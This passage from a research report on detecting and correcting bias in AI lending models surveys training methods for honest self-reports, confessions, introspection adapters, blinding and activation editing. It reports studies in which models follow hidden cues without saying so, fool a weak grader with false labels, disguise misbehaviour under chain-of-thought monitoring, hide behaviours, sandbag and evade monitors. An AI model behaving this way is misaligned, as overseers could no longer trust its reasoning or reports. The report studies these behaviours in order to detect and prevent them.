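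Reading the model's probabilities directly would take less computation. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' responses with and without information about race and gender. The average difference, ignoring direction, was 1.34 logits for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. A shift of 1.34 logits moves a probability of 50% to about 79%. An answer key for bias would also have to record the direction of each shift.

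Prompts suitable for this training already exist. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is female or male, or black or white. It found that reinforcement learning aimed only at helpfulness increased models' bias on such comparisons. If a developer trains a model to report its biases and then trains it to be more helpful, those biases could change, and the model's reports would have to change too to remain accurate.

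A convincing test could measure how 60 attributes affect one lending model's decisions, then train the model on correct reports about 40 of them. These 40 would all be harmless to admit, such as the length of the application or the order of its sections. The tester would then ask the model about the other 20, including race, gender, religion and some attributes with no effect. Another model, trained on the same 40 reports, would answer the same questions about the lending model. If the lending model answered more accurately than the other model, the developer could remove one of its biases with further training and check whether its report of that bias changed too.

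The result for race might differ from that for the harmless attributes, because earlier training may have taught the model to deny that race affects its answers. More practice in reporting the effects of harmless attributes probably wouldn't undo that.

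## Training a model to admit what it tends to leave out

Whether a model admits that race affects its decisions depends partly on how graders scored such admissions during reinforcement learning.

### Why silence can pay

In this invented example, a developer trains a lending model with a grader that scores biased decisions slightly higher, giving those influenced by race 2 extra points on average. The grader deducts 1 point whenever the reasoning mentions race. It catches unmentioned use of race 10% of the time and deducts 5 points when it does, so the average penalty for not mentioning it is 0.5 points.

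| What the model does | Gain from using race | Average deduction | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores race | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses race and mentions it | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses race and doesn't mention it | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Training will favour the third row, even if the model never calculates the odds. Mentioning race scores better than leaving it out only if the grader catches more than 20% of the omissions. Raising the deduction for mentioning race to 3 points would make the problem worse, because mentioning it would then score −1, while leaving it out would still score 1.5.

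According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reinforcement learning can also make models rely more on planted hints without a proportional rise in how often their reasoning discloses this.

The developer could instead ask the model for a separate report after each decision and score the report only for honesty. An accurate report earns 1 point, and the report doesn't affect the score for the decision. The model is then not penalized for admitting bias, but this doesn't guarantee honesty. If the grader still catches only 10% of false denials, a false denial earns 0.9 points on average, and a true admission scores higher only if the grader accepts it more than 90% of the time. A grader that reads one loan file has little basis for accepting an admission, because nothing in a single file shows whether race changed the decision. To check, the developer would have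 to rerun the decision with the applicant's race changed, many times if the model's decisions vary between runs.

### Teaching a model to mention a cue

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model to admit when a cue in the prompt influenced its answer, before reinforcement learning could reward it for leaving this out. They call the method verbalization fine-tuning, and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B using multiple-choice questions with planted cues that always pointed to a wrong answer.

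The researchers first ran the model with and without each cue to find answers that the cue had changed. The model almost never mentioned the cue in these cases, so they had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning the model had written without the cue. The edited version acknowledged the cue and ended with the wrong answer. Fine-tuning on these examples taught the model to mention two kinds of cue: black squares beside the answers, and an answer that the researchers had inserted before the model's reasoning as if the model had written it.

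The next stage used reinforcement learning to deliberately reward bad behaviour. In 90% of the examples, the question contained a cue pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned its reward by giving that answer. For comparison, the researchers put two other models through this stage, one with no preparation and one they had first trained to ignore cues. The table covers the five kinds of cue that neither preparation had used.

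| Preparation | Mentions the cue when it matters, before reinforcement learning | The same, afterwards | Answers that follow a cue without mentioning it, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Trained to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Trained to mention cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three models learned to follow the cues almost every time, so they differed only in how often they admitted it. The model that had first been trained to ignore cues admitted it least often, because that training had made it even less likely to mention them and the reward then taught it to follow them again. A developer who removes a bias and then continues training could run into the same problem.

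Before the flawed reward was introduced, though, training the model to ignore cues had worked better. The model trained this way followed a cue without mentioning it in 2.5% of answers, compared with 6% for the model trained to mention cues. When nothing rewards a bias, removing it may leave less hidden influence than teaching the model to disclose it.

The 94% is also less impressive than it looks. By the end, the cues determined nearly every answer, so a model could score perfectly by mentioning every cue, even if it couldn't detect which ones had affected its answers. Turpin and colleagues checked for false admissions using a balanced accuracy score, which averages how often the model mentions cues that changed its answer and how often it leaves out cues that didn't. Guessing scores 50%. The model scored 68% before reinforcement learning, peaked at 77% partway through, and fell to 57%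 as it began to mention cues almost every time. At the start, it had correctly left out 97% of the unfamiliar cues that hadn't changed its answer.

The admissions also became less useful. Early on, the model often named both the answer the hint suggested and the one it would otherwise have given. Later, it mostly reported that there was a hint, and the researchers counted this as an admission even when it was unclear whether the hint had changed the answer.

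Sometimes the model claimed to have been influenced when there was no cue. In one answer, it claimed to be biased towards the first options it had considered. This could be a false admission left over from training, or a real order effect like the one Rozado found in hiring. The researchers don't know which, but a tester could find out by reordering the options.

I'm more worried that such training could make a lending model more biased. The edited examples show reasoning in which the cue leads to the answer, so a model fine-tuned on sentences like "the applicant is Hindu, which inclines me to approve" might learn to reason from religion as well as to report it. Verbalization fine-tuning did slightly increase the influence of cues before reinforcement learning, and Turpin and colleagues warn that on harder tasks it could lead models to find exploits they would otherwise miss.

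### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other decisions

Mayne and colleagues scored explanations by how well they helped another model predict new decisions. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a similar score to train the model:

1. Run the model on a question with a cue and on the same question without it.
2. Give a second model, the simulator, the reasoning and answer from the first version, and have it predict the answer to the other version.
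3. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence correctly. Allow up to ten attempts.
4. Train the model to produce reasoning that led to correct predictions and avoid reasoning that didn't. Repeat for several rounds.

This method penalises false admissions directly. If the reasoning blames a cue that made no difference, the simulator predicts a change that doesn't happen.

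The training loss for each example is

loss = −R × log P(good reasoning) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − P(bad reasoning))

P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of reasoning together with its answer. R weights examples by whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

The best results came from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Before training, its reasoning revealed 12% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer. After training, it revealed 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the cases where the cue had made no difference. In one example from a different dataset, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and added that she thought it wasn't. After training, the model wrote that the act would normally be unacceptable but that it would adjust its answer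 to match her view.

Even a 3% false-alarm rate would be a problem when the bias is small. Suppose religion changes 37 loan decisions in every 1,000, the smallest number that could produce a 3.7-point effect. A model with the same error rates would admit religion's influence in about 32 of them and falsely report it in about 29 others.

The training worked on six kinds of cue that it hadn't included. Hase and Potts also compared it with verbalization fine-tuning, scoring both by the geometric mean of two rates: the share of real influences the model revealed and the share of harmless cues it didn't blame. Their method raised this score by 27 points, compared with 5 for verbalization fine-tuning.

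But it hardly helped with cues that argued against an answer, such as a computer comment marking an option as incorrect. In a test with Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer and only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. If the same is true of biases, a model could learn to disclose that a minority religion helped one applicant but not that a foreign surname hurt another. However, the cues against an answer all relied on negation, which language models have often handled badly, so the result may be due more to words like "incorrect" than to negative influences in general.

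The gains were also small when the changed question was a natural variation instead of the same question without a cue. On the sentence questions, reading the reasoning improved the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 points before training and 2.4 points afterwards. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved only because the model's answers had become easier to predict, and on a fifth dataset it did not improve. Hase and Potts found no transfer between training with cues and training with natural variations. A lender should therefore train on pairs of its own loan files and not expect training on professors' hints to carry over.

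Prompting, which requires no training, achieved part of the effect. The most effective prompt told Qwen exactly how the test worked, but the trained model still scored 25 points higher. Having gpt-oss-120b reason for longer made almost no difference.

### A separate report scored for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) applies the separate reward in practice. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, it receives a further instruction to write a confession. The model lists every instruction its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. During training, a grader scores the confession for accuracy and completeness, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer.

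*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the incentive with a programming task. If an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, training will favour the trick. When the model then has to confess, denying the trick might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can simply point to the line of code that cheats, and if the grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, honesty scores better.

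In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model to write sentences of a set length, using a grader that was bad at counting to score them. The model learned to fool the grader by putting "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model confessed nearly every time it had broken the rule. Even a grader that counts poorly can check a confession once it points out the false label.

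Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. The 4.4% also excludes false confessions, in which the model followed the instructions but said it hadn't. Barak and colleagues found that when the model hadn't misbehaved, it mostly denied misbehaving or didn't mention it, both before and after training. So training improved the detection of real misbehaviour without an obvious rise in false confessions, at least in their combined results.

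These results don't transfer easily to bias. The model and the grader can both check a false word count against the text, but a single loan decision contains no such evidence of religious bias. OpenAI considers it an advantage that the grader doesn't need to know whether the model really broke a rule, but such a grader would probably reward a confident denial of a bias it can't see. In OpenAI's tests, confessions failed mostly when the model was confused or hadn't realised it had made a mistake, and a model that can't detect its own religious bias is in the same position.

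Barak and colleagues found some direct evidence of this weakness. They gave monitoring models either the confession or the chain of thought, and tested whether the monitors could detect the influence of a hint or bias, for example. In many cases, the monitor with the confession did worse. They also point out that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and still not reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about.

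A bank could include "Do not let religion affect the decision" in its instructions, so that the confession would have to cover religion. To train the model to answer that part correctly, the developer would need to score the confession against counterfactual pairs. I haven't seen anyone combine confessions with counterfactual pairs, though it seems the obvious way to apply confessions to bias.

### An adapter that makes a model describe itself

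The three methods above train the same model that makes the decisions. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to other models and changes how they behave without altering their original weights.

The researchers made 682 modified copies of models such as Llama 3.3 70B, each given one main behaviour. Some copies always bought the cheapest home, while others played down fire risks or added spelling mistakes when asked to correct them. They then trained a single adapter so that any copy they attached it to would describe its own behaviour when asked a general question. A second round of training taught the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to plausible false ones. They trained the main adapter on six of the eight categories of behaviour.

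The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattering users or promoting a country's interests. The models had already been trained to deny these behaviours. An AI investigator with access to the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of its investigations, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least once.

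The scoring was generous, because the investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false reports, in which a model claims a behaviour that appeared in the adapter's training examples but that it doesn't have. In one test, two models had learned to underperform deliberately. With an adapter attached, they claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, but comparable models without that behaviour also did so in 15.8% of theirs.

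The adapter seems to rely partly on a learned guess about what kind of model it is attached to. Adding a hundred models with harmless behaviours to its training lowered the rate at which AuditBench models admitted harmful behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suggest that so many benign examples made the adapter less likely to report anything harmful. A bank that buys such a tool should therefore test it on models with no known bias to see how often it reports one anyway.

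The experiment most relevant to ordinary bias tested whether a model would report behaviour that was present before the adapter's training began. Normally the adapter is trained to make a model report what has been added to its base, but a religious bias may well be in the base model already. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models, treated each as the base, and trained an adapter on further modifications of it. The training data did not describe the original behaviour. The models reported that behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers had added it after training the adapter. Without an adapter, neither model ever reported it.

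So an adapter can sometimes reveal a behaviour that its own training never described, even one that was there from the start. But those two behaviours were planted, and both were much more distinctive than a 3.7-point shift in loan approvals.

### Changes that nobody intended

A lender that fine-tunes a model on old loan files might accidentally change the model's biases. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether models could report such side effects. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had made for various purposes.

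The researchers gave each fine-tuned version and its original model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, including cyberattacks, fraud and discrimination. Another model scored how far each answer complied, from 1 to 5. The researchers used the difference between the two models' scores as the correct answer when training the adapter, for example that the fine-tuned model had become slightly riskier on fraud. They also designed a new adapter that processes the original model's signals separately from the changes caused by fine-tuning.

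The hardest test used models and categories that were both absent from the training. The adapter had to report whether the model had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same:

| Method | Accuracy on Qwen3-14B | Accuracy on Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model without an adapter | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the most common training answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Classifier reading the model's activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
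| Standard adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| New adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The standard adapter was less accurate than a fixed answer on both models, and the new adapter clearly beat the fixed answer only on Qwen. Accuracy is a harsh measure here because it gives less weight to the less common outcomes, which a fixed answer never detects. When all outcomes are weighted equally, the new adapter scored 43.5 against the fixed answer's 21.7 on Qwen, and 26.3 against 22.5 on Gemma. It also wrote better free-form descriptions of the changes than the standard adapter. Still, these results are much weaker than those for planted behaviours, and Yoshida and colleagues accept that the classification results alone don't show a clear practical advantage over reading the activations.

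The categories measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, but a model that refuses to write racist abuse could still favour loan applicants of certain races. The adapter also learned to report changes from the original model. If the original favoured one religion and fine-tuning didn't change that, "largely unchanged" would be a correct answer, but it wouldn't help an applicant find out about the bias.

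### Why developers avoid grading the chain of thought

If a developer penalises biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, the model can avoid the penalty by dropping the bias or by no longer writing about it, and the second may be easier. Turpin and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which strong enough training against a chain-of-thought monitor taught models to disguise their misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

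Rewarding each step of the reasoning for looking sound has a similar weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes models that learned to write "convincing but disconnected" steps, which satisfied the grader but had no connection to the final answer. If a bank rewarded its loan model for well-argued explanations, the model could learn to write convincing paragraphs about an applicant's debt ratio even when its decision depended on something else.

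Verbalization fine-tuning and counterfactual simulation training also train the chain of thought, but they reward a model for revealing an influence, so the model gains nothing by hiding it. This makes them safer than a penalty, though the stock phrases about hints show that a model can learn to make formulaic admissions. Turpin and colleagues advise using the admissions to correct the faulty reward or discard affected answers, but not to penalize the model in further training. Confessions avoid the problem by training a separate text instead of the chain of thought.

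Leaving a model's reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in the model card a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). According to the system card passage in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. OpenAI found this in its standard tests, and also ran tests that gave the model an incentive to evade monitoring.

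OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in apparently unrelated text, and reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results concern misbehaviour in general, so a lender can't infer from them how often Astra would mention an applicant's religion.

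The published evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI graded Astra's reasoning, and there are other possible causes. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped Transformers, networks that pass text through the same layers several times and so can do more work without writing it down. Several experts quoted in the article were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody can read a model's reasoning. If that happens, methods that improve the chain of thought will have less written reasoning to improve. Confessions might still work, since OpenAI found that they did when a model answered without any chain of thought.

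### What each method could find in a loan model

For a bias that nobody planted, the main difference between the methods is how much someone has to know in advance:

| Method | What the developer needs first | How a religious bias could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalization fine-tuning | Cues that are known to change answers | Religion may be too unlike the cues in training. |
| Counterfactual simulation training | Pairs of inputs with measured decisions | The decision rarely changes, so reasoning that omits religion still predicts well. |
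| Confessions | An instruction or question that covers religion | The model may not detect the bias, and the grader can't check a denial. |
| Introspection adapters | Hundreds of modified models with known behaviours | The bias may be too weak, or lost among false reports. |

Counterfactual simulation training looks like the best choice when a lender has already found a bias with paired tests. It could make the model's explanations mention the bias to the people affected, but it doesn't help the lender discover it. The training needs enough pairs in which religion really changed the decision, so the lender should estimate the model's probability of approval on each version to keep random flips out of the training examples.

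Introspection adapters are better for finding factors nobody has suspected, because they work with open questions. But they give so many false reports that a lender should treat their answers only as a list of attributes to test, alongside those proposed by software like Arcuschin and colleagues'. If an adapter names ten attributes and only one affects approvals, the lender has run nine unnecessary tests but found a bias it would otherwise have missed.

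## Correcting a bias once it is known

Once a bank knows that its model favours applicants from minority religions by 3.7 points, its options depend on how much control it has over the model. Anyone who writes the prompt can tell the model to be fair. A bank that controls the software around the model can also hide applicants' religion from it or adjust its scores. Editing the model's activations requires its weights, which a bank that reaches the model over the internet doesn't have. Of these methods, only the instruction relies on the model to correct itself. It takes almost no effort to try, but its effect is hard to predict.

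### Telling the model to be fair

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea that a model can avoid harmful output simply when asked. They tested Anthropic models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). All had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers. The models answered each question as written, then with a request for an unbiased answer, and then with that request plus a prompt to think in writing about how to avoid bias.

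On BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups, asking the largest model to avoid bias and to reason before answering cut its bias score by 84%. The ability to correct bias when asked appeared at about 22 billion parameters and generally improved with size. But the score came from questions whose correct answer is always that there isn't enough information to tell, so a model could remove its measured bias by declining to choose. A loan model usually can't do that, because it has to approve or reject.

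Their test of law school admissions is closer to lending. The model decided whether to admit a student to a course, and only the student's race varied. Without any instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than a white one. With the request and the reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student, a larger bias in the opposite direction.

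The size of this overcorrection depended on how long the model had trained. With the request alone, the model treated the two groups equally after about 600 steps of reinforcement learning, and favoured Black students after further training. With both the request and reasoning, it treated them equally after about 200 steps. A bank can't tell how long its model was trained, so it has to measure the result.

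Ganguli and colleagues never told the models what they meant by bias or how they would measure it. The models still responded sensibly, which is impressive, but a model without a target can easily correct too little or too much. The models were more precise when the request was more specific. In a test where models filled in pronouns for people in various jobs, the largest models could closely match the real share of women in each job when told what it was.

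Later work questions whether models that correct themselves recognise what was wrong. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also cite a 3.8-billion-parameter model that could self-correct after safety training, so self-correction does not always require 22 billion parameters. Instructions helped. On BBQ's questions about age, they raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 59% to 87%, and to 99% when the model also reasoned.

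The same model was poor at judging what it had corrected. For four of six kinds of bias, self-correction made it worse at identifying which group a question stereotyped. In a test of offensive language, self-correction made the model's answers less toxic more often than the model could correctly pick the less toxic of two of its own answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that moral self-correction is not innate and probably depends on shallow associations between words.

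The toxicity result only weakly supports this, because the answers averaged just 0.053 in toxicity before any correction, and many of the pairs were probably close to ties. A model might also avoid a stereotype without being able to name its target. Still, if the correction depends on familiar wording, it should break down when the rest of the prompt changes, and there is good evidence that it does.

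### Fair in the test, biased in use

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which job candidates to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In simple tests like those in earlier studies, the instructions reduced bias to nearly zero.

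The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 points to 11, although the instructions against bias had not changed. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial biases of 6 to 9 points when they answered yes or no directly. The bias disappeared when these models reasoned first, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

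A preference of similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, so those phrases do not appear to explain it. The models' reasoning did not help detect the preference. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's race or gender, but its reasoning contained no acknowledgment of either.

A bank should test a fairness instruction inside the full prompt it will use, and retest it whenever any part of that prompt changes. This is a good reason to run the context-specific audits that Knowledge at Wharton recommends.

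Instructions can also fail against a bias that the model develops while doing a task. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models played a hiring game from psychology. In each of 40 rounds, the model filled a job from four candidates, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every candidate had a 90% chance of success in every job. But a model that saw a Tufa succeed as a doctor tended to keep hiring Tufas for similar jobs, so it never found out that the others were just as good.

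To measure the resulting segregation, the researchers sorted the jobs into four types and calculated

stratification = 2 − average entropy of each group's jobs, in bits

The result is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four types and 2 if each group gets only one type. Random hiring scored 0.25, because a few hires per group rarely spread perfectly evenly. People scored 0.84, and the leading models averaged 1.39. Newer and larger models segregated more than their predecessors, even though they do better on BBQ.

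Telling the models to be fair, reminding them of their own values or describing the city's commitment to fairness sometimes helped a little. Adding diversity to the goal the models had to maximise worked far better. Most models then spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would, although Gemini remained biased.

This suggests that a model responds better to a numerical goal than to a general appeal. But the remedy doesn't transfer easily to lending, because a bank that rewards its model for spreading approvals evenly across religions makes religion a factor in the decision. Wu and colleagues also point out that enforcing diversity can lower overall success if the groups differ in something relevant, such as education.

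### Asking a model to decide as if it didn't know

A model told to ignore an applicant's race has to work out what it would have decided without that information. People are bad at this. For example, once they know how something turned out, they misjudge what they would have predicted. Christian and Mazor's *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* tests whether models do any better.

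The researchers wrote 65 scenarios that each called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with "yes" always the favourable answer. Combining each scenario with two genders and four races gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and used "they" for the person, giving blinded baselines that show how each model answers without that information. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 and measured every answer in logits, here the log-odds of "yes" against "no".

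They then added instructions and measured how far each answer was from its blinded baseline, ignoring direction:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would decide if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Rewrite the case without race and gender, then judge only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

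Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, but most reduced the average differences between groups, which are the usual measure of fairness. The first three instructions reduced them only partly, though, as both models still favoured Black people and Qwen still favoured women under two of them. With the rewriting instruction, neither race nor gender had a detectable effect on average.

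A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model that doesn't know an applicant's race gives a 50% chance of approval, which is 0 logits. When it knows the race, it gives Black applicants +1 and white applicants −1. When told to ignore race, it gives everyone +5, or a 99% chance. This removes the difference between the groups, but the model now approves almost everyone instead of about half. In the experiment, asking Qwen what it would decide without the information pushed its answers towards "yes", particularly where the blinded answer was "no". A lender that checked only for differences between groups would not notice the extra approvals until borrowers defaulted.

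The distances in logits may overstate the practical damage. A shift of 9.24 logits multiplies the odds by about 10,000, but a shift toward "yes" doesn't change an answer that was already "yes". Some of the shift could also come from the extra wording.

Prompts meant to correct a bias sometimes reversed it. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants of every race by an average of 0.67 logits, but when asked what it would decide without knowing applicants' demographics, it favoured female applicants by 1.95 logits. In the same scenario, Qwen slightly preferred women at first, then clearly preferred men after being told not to discriminate.

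### Consulting a blinded copy

A person who knows an applicant's race can't choose to forget it, but software can send the same model a file that omits it. Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool to do this itself. The model writes a prompt, the tool sends it to a copy of the model that has seen none of the conversation, and the model reads the copy's answer before deciding.

The models used the tool mostly when the instruction called for it. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted its copy 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When asked what they would decide if they didn't know the applicant's race and gender, Qwen consulted its copy only 8% of the time and GPT-4.1 35%. The models almost never used the tool when told "Do not discriminate", although that instruction is probably closer to what a bank would write.

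The models also made mistakes when removing the information. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these prompts, but when told to ignore race and gender, it left in gendered pronouns 33% of the time. Qwen left them in 78% of the time. Sometimes a model sent the copy the facts without the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

To test how models use a good blinded answer, the researchers removed the information themselves and gave each model the answer its copy produced without it. Both models mostly accepted that answer. Their final answers were closer to the blinded baseline than with any instruction alone or with no instruction, and they no longer significantly favoured any group.

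This shows that models will use a blinded answer, but it doesn't show that they can reliably obtain one. If a bank's software has already produced a properly redacted file, the bank can use the blinded decision directly. Asking the unblinded model to confirm that decision only gives the model a chance to change it. The tool is more useful in open-ended conversations, where nobody can prepare a redacted version in advance.

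A second experiment showed that a model can overcorrect when it is left to make the final judgement. The researchers wrote 60 disputes, such as an argument between flatmates about washing up, and gave the models both sides of each. They varied which side belonged to the user and which came first, making 240 prompts. Both models strongly favoured the user, Qwen by 16.10 logits and GPT-4.1 by 9.34. When told not to be biased in the user's favour, GPT-4.1 favoured the other person by 5.94 logits.

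The blinded copies received the same accounts, attributed to "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 accepted its copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Qwen showed a similar difference, at 94% and 89%. Its reported overall rate of 85% is lower than both, so at least one of these figures must describe something else. Both models still favoured the user, but much less than with instructions alone.

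Christian and Mazor interpret these overrides as knowing bias, because the model had an unbiased answer in front of it. That may be too strong, since the words "my side" were still in the conversation and could have influenced the final answer in the same way as before. Whatever the cause, the log contains both the copy's verdict and the model's different decision, so an auditor can find every override. A loan officer who mentions wanting to approve an application could have the same effect, so a bank should count how often its model departs from the blinded answer and in whose favour.

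GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are no longer recent models, and newer ones may be better at imagining what they would decide. Christian and Mazor expect the problem to persist, because a more capable model also has more complicated behavior to predict. Their guess is reasonable, but they tested only two models.

### Subtracting the bias

If a model returns a score, such as a probability of approval, a bank can subtract the measured bias from it. The danger is that an average can hide opposite effects. Suppose a stated minority religion raises the score by 10 points in half of the applications and lowers it by 4 in the other half. The average bias is +3, so the bank subtracts 3 points from every application that states a minority religion:

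| | First half | Second half | Average | Average size, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +10 | −4 | +3 | 7 |
| After | +7 | −7 | 0 | 7 |

The typical applicant's score is still wrong by 7 points, and the people the model already penalised now lose 7 points instead of 4, but an audit that reports only the average would show no remaining bias. As Christian and Mazor argue about disputes, a bias in favour of one person doesn't make up for a bias against someone else.

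If the bank can tell the two halves apart, for instance because one is salaried and the other self-employed, it can subtract 10 points from one and add 4 to the other. Each correction is then estimated from half as many files, so with 2,500 pairs as noisy as those in the invented loan example, the standard error rises from about 0.75 to 1.1 points. If nobody knows what separates the halves, no single offset will correct both.

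An offset also requires the bank to know each applicant's religion and treat people differently because of it, which may itself be disparate treatment. If the model returns only "approve" or "reject", the bank has no score to adjust and would have to reverse some approvals without knowing which ones the bias caused. An offset also stops being accurate when the size of the bias changes. If an employer had subtracted the 2 points that Karvonen and Marks measured for Mistral in the simple test, about 9 points would have remained once the prompt described the company. The bank should also base the offset on measurements, because a self-report that understates the bias would leave part of it in place.

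Sometimes it is better to score both versions of each file and use the average. An applicant who scores 50 without the sentence on religion and 60 with it then gets 55 either way. This removes the sentence's effect for every applicant, whichever direction it runs in, and nobody has to estimate its size. Averaging requires scoring each file twice, so if the bank can delete the sentence, deletion achieves the same equality with half the scoring. Averaging is most useful for things that can't be left out, such as the order in which two candidates appear in a model's input.

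### Editing the model's activations

Having shown that instructions fail in realistic prompts, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race and gender inside the model. Much as Fuentes and Mueller did for expertise, they averaged the activations for each group, using short invented scenarios in which the person's race or gender varied. If r₁ and r₂ are the averages at one layer for white and Black people, the direction for race is

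d = (r₁ − r₂) / (s + 0.0001)

u = d / ‖d‖

Here s is the standard deviation of each activation. Dividing by it stops a few naturally large activations from dominating, and the second line scales the direction to length 1. The midpoint between the groups along this direction is

b = ½(r₁ · u + r₂ · u)

When the model reads a real résumé and produces activations v, the edit replaces them with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

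The product v · u measures where the résumé lies along the race direction, and the edit moves the résumé to the midpoint between the two group averages. If the averages are 6 and 2, the midpoint is 4, so the edit moves a résumé at 5.5 down by 1.5 and one at 2.3 up by 1.7. An offset would instead move every case by the same amount. The software repeats the edit for gender and applies both edits at every layer and every word fragment. The technique is called affine concept editing.

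In four open models, Karvonen and Marks's method reduced bias in realistic prompts to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 points in all of them. The directions it used came from invented scenarios but still worked on real résumés. An earlier attempt they cite, by Nguyen and Tan, roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but transferred poorly between prompts, so the difference in method seems to matter. Even so, a remaining bias of 2.5 points would be about two-thirds as large as the religion effect in the loan test.

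The edit did some damage to the models' general ability, which the researchers checked with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge:

| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

A cruder edit, which set the race and gender components to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. With the midpoint, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points in prompts that had shown no bias. Neither check shows that the edited models still choose the best candidates, because a model can accept the same number of people but different ones.

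The experiment covered only Black and white candidates, and only men and women. A lender worried about religious bias would need to find new directions for its applicants' religions and test whether editing all of them at once did more damage.

### Where blinding fails

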